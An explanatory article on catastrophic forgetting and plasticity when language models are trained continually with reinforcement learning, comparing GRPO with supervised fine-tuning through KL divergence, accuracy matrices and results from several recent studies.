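# Stability and plasticity in the continual reinforcement learning of language models

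## What continual reinforcement learning is, and how forgetting is measured

Continual reinforcement learning means training a model with reinforcement learning across a succession of tasks, environments or users, starting each round from the weights the last round produced. A language model trained this way keeps changing after its first release as it learns from scored attempts at tasks. New training may damage what the model learned earlier, and after enough of it the model may become slow to learn anything further. Stability means keeping earlier skills and behaviour during new training, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new from that training.

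Developers usually avoid both problems by training a model in large blocks and freezing its weights on release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A chatbot's apparent memory is text in a separate database that the model can access.

### How reinforcement trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Because the output is drawn at random from those probabilities, the same prompt can produce many different answers.

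Reinforcement learning starts with a prompt, such as a math problem. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt, and a program or a second model scores it. This score is called the reward, and for a math problem it might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, roughly the score expected on that prompt, to get the advantage. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to make tokens more probable if their rollout had a positive advantage and less probable if it had a negative one. The updated model then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

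Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example outputs, rather than scoring its own attempts. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in those examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the outputs come from the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the advantage and the current model generates the outputs, which makes the training on-policy. On-policy training can only strengthen or weaken answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas SFT can push the model towards text it would almost never have written.

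*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm behind much of the research on this subject, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard method estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

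Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

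This is why GRPO needs many samples per prompt. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 for each question, and their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also improved on Chinese-language tests that the reinforcement stage had left out, so new training does not always weaken other abilities. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. When one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but when four succeed, each gets 1.00. Leaving out the division removes that bias but also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem, which may be the most useful signal.

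### KL divergence, and where to measure it

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outputs of P × ln(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time before training and 90% of the time after, the divergence from the new model to the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The divergence from the old model to the new is 0.51.

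If the new model stopped answering "no" altogether, the first figure would level off at 0.69, while the second would grow without limit. Wolfe uses this asymmetry in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* to contrast SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT amounts to minimising the divergence from the example data to the model, so the model is penalised heavily for giving low probability to any answer in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimising the divergence from the model to an ideal policy, which allows the model to concentrate on some good answers and leave out the rest.

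GRPO in its original form includes such a penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. But the algorithm computes it on prompts from the task in hand. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, separate this new-task KL from prior-task KL, the same comparison on prompts from tasks learned earlier. Only the second bears directly on forgetting, and they prove a bound for it:

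change in expected reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H/2 × prior-task KL)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum output length in tokens, and the KL is the average per-token divergence from the old policy to the new one, measured on text generated by the old policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and outputs of up to 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 caps the loss at about 22 percentage points. At 0.002 the cap reaches 100 points, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The bound therefore gives a reason to monitor the divergence, but for long outputs it is too loose to predict the loss.

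The choice of reference model also affects how far a model can drift. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration. The penalty then limits drift only within each iteration, so the model can end up far from where it began after many iterations.

### What makes training continual

Wolfe's description of continual learning emphasizes order and changing data: the model meets new data over time and cannot go back to the old data unless someone has stored it. Long training alone therefore doesn't count as continual learning here. Forgetting is unlikely when the new data resembles the old, but very likely when it differs. Most experiments present whole tasks one after another. A streaming set-up, which makes a brief update for each new piece of data, is closer to learning from live users. For comparison, researchers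 often train one model on all the tasks together and treat its performance as the upper limit.

Luo and colleagues express the aim of continual reinforcement learning as maximising, while training on task i, the expected reward on that task minus λ times the total reward lost on all earlier tasks since the model learned each of them. λ sets the weight of stability relative to plasticity. The objective counts only the new task when λ is zero, and the best policy may be one that hardly learns when λ is very high.

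Replay is the oldest way to ease that trade-off. It mixes old or regenerated examples into the new training, so that the model continues to train on old behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example from ordinary next-token training, without reinforcement learning. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 12.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. Training on code raised its score to 25.0%, and further training on mathematics alone lowered it back to 12.2%. When the same amounts of code and mathematics were mixed into one stage, the model scored 29.3%.

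*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) gives a more extreme case under SFT, where accuracy on an old task fell from 100% to 5.43% without replay and to 97.83% with it. The model with replay also did slightly better on the new task. But on independent test sets that required a strict response format, it kept only 73.96%, so replay protected some of the old behaviour much better than the rest. Replay also needs earlier training data, which the developers of an open model may never have published.

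Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original weights and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. With the adapter on, answers to old prompts can still change, so LoRA limits the number of trained weights but doesn't guarantee stability.

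An agent can also learn with its weights frozen, by saving notes, procedures or past cases and reading them later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, treats updating the weights and updating stored memory as two routes to continual learning that a system can combine. Catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something else, results from updating the weights.

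### What can be stable or unstable

Skills such as solving equations, writing code and reading charts are the easiest part of a model to check, because benchmarks exist for them. Everyday behaviour is how the model answers when nobody is testing a skill, including the length, tone and language of its answers and how closely it follows instructions. Safety behaviour includes refusing harmful requests, and avoiding deception and damaging actions when the model works as an agent. Any of these can get worse while the others do not. For example, a model might keep the same mathematics score while its answers double in length, or while it starts to comply with requests it used to refuse. Unintended changes in output caused by training are called drift.

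Learning from users exposes the last two kinds in particular. Transformer warns that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training over time. The system is hypothetical, but these risks are why skill scores alone cannot show whether continual training is safe.

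Forgetting also differs from loss of plasticity, which is a decline, after much training, in how well or how fast a network learns new things. Forgetting shows up on old tasks, but to detect a loss of plasticity, experimenters have to train the model on something new and compare its progress with that of a less-trained model. A heavy penalty on change can also slow learning, but this isn't a loss of plasticity, because the slowness ends when the penalty is removed.

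The tension between stability and plasticity is older than language models. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, recounts in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* that he named it the stability-plasticity dilemma, and *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* dates the term to the 1970s. The best-known demonstration came in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network 17 addition problems involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set correctly. The interference was catastrophic only when the network learned the two sets in sequence rather than together.

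Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place that result at one end of a continuum. At the other end is entrenchment, where the first patterns a network learned are so fixed in its weights that it hardly learns later ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, looked for a point in between. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and pulls harder on the weights that mattered most to the old task. When the pull was equally strong on every weight, the network kept much more of the old task than with plain training but could not learn the new one properly.

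### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the bookkeeping that most later work uses in some form. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on all of them. The entry a(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in per cent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
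|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | | |
| Task 2 | 70 | 75 | |
| Task 3 | 60 | 72 | 78 |

The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Its mean, (80 + 75 + 78)/3 = 77.7, measures plasticity. The bottom row holds the final accuracies, with a mean of (60 + 72 + 78)/3 = 70.0. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of training, which here is ((60 − 80) + (72 − 75))/2 = −11.5. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training helped on the earlier tasks.

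The gap between the two means is 7.7, smaller than 11.5, because it also averages in the last task, which the model has had no chance to forget. For T tasks, the gap equals the negative of backward transfer times (T − 1)/T. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a different measure, subtracting a task's final accuracy from its best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint. On the table above this also gives 11.5. But if training on task 2 had raised task 1 from 80 to 85 before the final fall to 60, backward transfer would stay at −11.5 and this measure would rise to 14.0. Forgetting figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

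The cells above the diagonal, empty here, would show how well the model does on tasks it has not yet trained on. Comparing them with the starting model's scores gives forward transfer. Pretrained models can already do many things that are not in the training sequence, so *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, also tests the model on held-out tasks to see whether those abilities survive.

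A model that learns little has little to forget, so it can look stable. A second model might score 45 on task 1 after training on it, 45 and 44 on tasks 1 and 2 after training on task 2, and 44, 44 and 46 on all three after training on task 3. Its backward transfer is −0.5, far better than the first model's −11.5. But the first model is still much better overall, because its mean final accuracy is 70.0, compared with 44.7 for the second.

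Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network in sequence on twenty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the images rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through the data and −0.40 with five. Together with the final accuracies of 0.53 and 0.43, these figures imply that mean accuracy just after learning each task was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The one-pass network looked five times as stable, but it had learned much less in the first place, so a forgetting score should be reported with a measure of how well the tasks were first learned.

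Measures based on the full matrix can still miss forgetting. Backward transfer is an average, so a loss of 20 points on one task and a gain of 20 on another give a score of zero. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that such metrics mix the damage done by new learning with its benefits, and that a model can lose knowledge without an immediate fall in performance. They propose measuring forgetting by how consistent a learner's predictions are from one update to the next. Researchers still commonly use the matrix because they need only test sets to fill it in.

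### How serious the obstacle is

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much these problems stand in the way of more capable AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that existing training and what a model learns from its context might be enough without it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. He considers catastrophic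 forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Others expect long context to make weight updates unnecessary, because a model that can read six months of experience on a job at once would not need to store it in its weights. Patel sets out that case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and rejects it, arguing that a store which grows with every user does not scale and that compressing experience into weights helps a model to generalise. The frozen-weight approach still needs much improvement. In *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, the best of 17 agent systems passed 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second try, though the benchmark did not test whether agents that update their weights would do better. In December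 2025, Patel expected that AI companies would soon release something they call continual learning, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

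## Learning one new task: reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The simplest test of stability is to teach a trained model one new task and then check what it can still do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran this test in *RL's Razor* with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged old skills far less. They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's output probabilities. Other researchers have since found the same gap in other models, but in some of those cases a smaller learning rate (the size of each weight update) removes most of it.

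### One new task at many settings

Three of the four tasks used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. Separate copies learned to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions and choose the right calls to software tools. In the fourth task, OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, learned to pick up a can in a simulator.

Both methods used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote solutions to the math problems and GPT-4o wrote answers to the chemistry questions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Another robot model, RT-1, supplied successful demonstrations with the can. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The language models trained with GRPO, making 64 attempts at each prompt. The researchers left out the usual KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away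 from its starting point.

They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, IFEval for following precise instructions, and HumanEval for programming. They measured it in the robot model by testing how well it opened and closed drawers.

To avoid mistaking weak learning for stability, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) and other settings. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on the old ones. Each method's Pareto frontier is the set of its models that none of its other models beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. Comparing the two frontiers shows how much old skill each method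 loses for a given new-task accuracy at its best settings.

Along the reinforcement learning frontier, old skills stayed almost level as new-task accuracy rose, while along the SFT frontier they fell. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss of old skills. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old ability at moderate new-task accuracy but lost it quickly near the highest accuracy. When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher scores but lost old skills in the same way.

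Benchmark scores can also fall for shallow reasons, such as a change in answer format. To check for deeper change, the researchers took models with similar accuracy on the new task, fed them random Wikipedia paragraphs, and compared which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with SFT scored 0.56.

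### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Finding out what determines forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, which would require too much compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in most language tasks, many different sets of output probabilities therefore give perfect accuracy.

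They first trained a three-layer network on 500 digit images and 500 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. Then they trained it further on digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for answering with any digit of the right parity. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another labelled even digits either 0 or 4 and odd digits either 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved during training.

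The two SFT versions had different frontiers. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against new-task KL, all the methods fell on one curve. They then tried other measures of change and computed R² for each, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Change from the base network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
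| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, by spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by summed absolute change | 0.34 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. In the language models, KL(base‖new) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which leaves over a quarter of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in estimating both the divergence and the forgetting. The measure is still convenient because it needs no data from old tasks, but this is also the main objection to it. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task limits forgetting only when new and old prompts are similar.

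To test whether the divergence causes the forgetting or only correlates with it, the researchers also intervened on it. In ParityMNIST they could calculate, for each image, the fully accurate output distribution closest to the starting network's. Networks trained by SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. In another run, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that the final output distribution matters more than the algorithm that produced it. But nobody can compute the oracle distribution for open-ended text, so this evidence comes only from the toy network.

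### On-policy data or negative examples

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own outputs and lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues added two methods that each have only one of them, and ran all four methods on the chemistry questions.

The first addition, 1–0 REINFORCE, is on-policy but uses no negative examples, since it samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. The second, SimPO, is not on-policy. It trains on fixed pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer from outside models, using the incorrect one as a negative example and raising the probability of the correct one relative to it. 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, the two on-policy methods, also reached the same accuracy as the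 other two with a much smaller KL divergence.

The test suggests that on-policy data is the cause, whereas Lai and colleagues attribute the effect to the way reinforcement learning weights its attempts. The test covers one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

### Why sampling from the model keeps it close

Suppose the base model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and only A and B are correct. Sampling many answers and discarding every C leaves 85.7% A and 14.3% B, the same 6-to-1 ratio as before. Lemma 5.1 in *RL's Razor* states that this filtered distribution has the smallest KL(new‖base) of all distributions that are always correct.

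The proof is short. For any always-correct distribution q,

KL(q‖base) = KL(q‖filtered base) − ln(base model's probability of being correct)

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q equals the filtered distribution and positive otherwise, so the filtered distribution gives the minimum. In the example this is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). A model that always answers A has a divergence of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, and one that always answers B has a divergence of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats. All three distributions are fully accurate. An SFT dataset written by an expert who prefers B therefore moves the model over six times as far in KL divergence as the task requires.

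Theorem 5.2 extends this to training. A policy gradient method samples from the current model, gives weight to the correct answers and moves the model towards that filtered distribution. The model may not be able to match it exactly, because the same weights also determine its answers to other prompts. It then samples again from wherever it has landed. According to the theorem, the repeated procedure converges to

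π† = arg min KL(π‖base), over the always-correct policies π that the model can represent

The theorem is about minimising KL(new‖base), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new), so the theorem alone doesn't explain the experiments. At perfect accuracy KL(base‖new) is infinite, because the base model gave C a probability of 0.3 and the new one gives it zero, so policies can only be usefully compared on this measure at success rates below 100%. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) contains a proof that covers this case. Among policies with equal success rates, KL(base‖new) is smallest for the one that keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. At 99% success in the example, that policy has a KL(base‖new) of 0.78 nats, while one that answers B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each has 3.25. The same reweighting therefore minimises both divergences.

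The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. The theorem requires the set of policies that the model can represent to be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. It gives exponential families as an example, but these are generally not convex. For instance, the distributions of two independent coin flips form an exponential family, but an equal blend of "always both heads" and "always both tails" gives coins that always match and so are not independent. The detailed proof assumes an exponential family instead of convexity, and Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

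Even where both assumptions hold, ordinary training can miss the predicted end point. This happens in a model with one adjustable score for each of the three answers, which can represent any set of probabilities above zero. Because A appears in the samples six times as often as B, each small update raises A's score more than B's. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is at about 96% and B at 3%, whereas the theorem predicts 85% and 14%. With enough training, A's probability approaches 100%. The proof allows for inexact updates only if their errors add up to a finite total, and the errors from small gradient steps do not.

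*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same collapse in a model of reasoning strategies. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, whereas even a slight penalty keeps the base model's proportions among the strategies that training favours. The paper also compares a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

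So policy gradient training does not always find the closest accurate policy. In the example it finishes at 0.51 nats, much nearer to the closest policy's 0.36 than to the 2.30 of an outside expert who answers B. This is enough to explain a gap between the methods, but it does not guarantee that reinforcement learning forgets little.

Reinforcement learning does sometimes cause forgetting. Cheng and colleagues used it to train the Qwen model and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 math problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. Their explanation is that training on math reinforces some strategies and suppresses others, and an unrelated task may depend on the suppressed ones. SFT hurt Gemma on every task they tested outside mathematics. It hurt Qwen less, probably because a larger Qwen model had written the training examples.

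### The same comparison on more models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model learned instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, on the MATH benchmark and on two safety tests, one for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and one for refusal of harmful requests. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the example answers.

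These are the results for the two larger models. Each cell gives the change on the new task and then the average change on the others, in percentage points:

| Model | New task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
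| Qwen 7B | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

GRPO learned more than SFT in three of the six cases and less in the other three, so its stability was not just a result of learning less.

Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning was responsible for its stability. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they used a KL penalty in their main runs, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models learning IFEval. They then replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which does not compare an attempt with others for the same prompt. When trained this way on MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 8.6 points and lost nothing on other tasks. When trained on Countdown, it also lost nothing on other tasks, but it gained only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 under GRPO, so this result is weaker evidence of stability.

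### The mode-seeking explanation

SFT and reinforcement learning minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning is usually expected to forget more because it is mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on some peaks of the target distribution and may abandon others, while SFT spreads probability to cover them all.

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show that the starting model affects which objective forgets less. They represent the model's outputs as points on a line, with peaks where outputs are common. If the model starts with a single peak, which has to move from old behaviour to new, the SFT objective forgets less, as is usually expected. By the time the model covers 90% of the new peak, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning one. If the model starts with two peaks, one for old behaviour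 and a smaller one nearer to the new task, the reinforcement learning objective forgets less. It moves the smaller peak to the new task and leaves the old peak largely intact, while the SFT objective takes probability from the old peak to cover the new data and loses 0.12 of the overlap.

The second case is more realistic because a real language model already has many kinds of behaviour. But the protection is limited, since the model trained with the reinforcement learning objective also began to forget when the new peak was further from the model's second peak.

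*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* points out that SFT in this comparison fits only new data, while reinforcement learning fits a target mixture that already includes the old behaviour. In real training, the KL penalty adds the old behaviour to the target, yet Chen and colleagues found the penalty mostly unnecessary. The simulation therefore illustrates how old behaviour could survive, but it assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

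### How recent the model's own data must be

Sampling new outputs at every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested versions of on-policy training that need less. Self-SFT samples answers once from the initial model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two epochs (full passes through the data). Iterative-SFT does the same but samples again from the current model at the start of each epoch. On IFEval and MMLU, Iterative-SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

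Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. When MMLU was the new task, the smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on the other tasks after Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Lemma 5.1, because correct answers sampled from the base model come from exactly the filtered distribution that is closest according to the lemma.

The measured divergences help explain this. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the small Llama's KL(base‖new) was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Self-SFT moved the model far from its base even though the training data was close to the base model. Repeated large updates on a finite set of examples can push a model well past the distribution the examples came from.

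Chen and colleagues also used these measurements to test the proposed law. Across their two smallest models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and forgetting was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, but the relationship was less consistent between the two SFT variants. Divergence values were not comparable across tasks. The smallest Qwen lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, while the smallest Llama lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown. New-task KL is therefore more useful for comparing methods on one task than as a universal measure of forgetting.

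### How much of the gap comes from the settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, make the strongest challenge to the on-policy explanation. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the SFT learning rates from the released training script, and reproduced the severe forgetting. Then they changed only the learning rate and the batch size. Each cell again gives the change on the new task and then on the others:

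| Llama model, new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, cutting the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 128 to 16 turned a 33-point drop into a slight gain, and the model also learned the new task better. GRPO kept a clear advantage only in the 1-billion-parameter model.

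Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT, and found that it reduced forgetting but that the model never reached the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. A difference in batch size may explain the disagreement. Over the same number of epochs, batches of 16 give eight times as many updates as batches of 128, so a model can learn the task in many small steps.

This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, because its frontiers already cover learning rates down to 0.00001 and batch sizes down to 16. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless struggled to reproduce forgetting as severe as earlier work reported, and they do not know why. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, their best SFT setting gained 34.6 points on the same chemistry questions and lost an average of 1.4 points across nine old skills.

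Tuning did not remove the trade-off in every case. When the same model learned questions from the US bar exam, the best SFT setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Its MATH score fell by about 19 points, and its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 21.5 to 10.7. Self-distillation, an on-policy way of learning from examples, gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. It was less sensitive to the learning rate than SFT, but it also forgot badly when the rate was high.

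It therefore seems that on-policy training leaves a wider margin for error in retaining old skills, but is not the only way to retain them. That margin matters because developers usually choose settings by new-task accuracy alone, and runs with almost equal new-task accuracy can differ greatly in what they forget. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the sum of the new-task gain and the change in old skills. They selected the same settings with three benchmarks of old skills, covering knowledge, mathematics and refusals, as with all nine.

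They also found that most of the damage was to tasks where the model has to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers, such as code and mathematics, but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. The model may still have some of the knowledge that these studies count as forgotten, but no longer express it in a usable form.

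### Sparse weight updates and bfloat16

Reinforcement learning might also preserve old abilities better because it updates fewer weights, as Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared published checkpoints from before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The type of data seemed to matter more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while a preference-learning method applied to unfamiliar data left only about 7%.

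Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern and traced it to the number format. Most training stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, but a single update at a common learning rate typically moves it by about 0.000003. It would take about 13 such updates in the same direction to change the stored value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

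Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, partly accept the rounding explanation. Using a stricter test of whether bfloat16 weights had changed, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity, as the explanation predicts. But they argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause, because common training software accumulates updates in float32, so small changes are not permanently lost. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes float32 updates that change nearly every weight while about 99% of the bfloat16 copy stays the same from one update to the next.

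Zhu and colleagues also found a pattern in where the visible changes occur. They compared five models trained from the same base on different data and with different algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, while SFT altered them. The location of the changes could still help to explain retention. The count of unchanged weights does not help to explain it, because the count depends on the number format and the learning rate, and the float32 models did just as well without any sparsity.

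### What remains unexplained

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task harms old skills. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by examining the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to answer science questions. They identified which of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, mattered for answering. After two epochs, SFT had kept 59.0% of the heads that the base model relied on, and reinforcement learning had kept 72.5%.

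The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old skills than the SFT model did, even though its outputs on old tasks had diverged further from the base model's. If that result holds up, output divergence does not fully predict forgetting, even when measured on the old tasks. But the study covers only one model, and its reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model rather than the base model, so it does not compare the two methods on equal terms.

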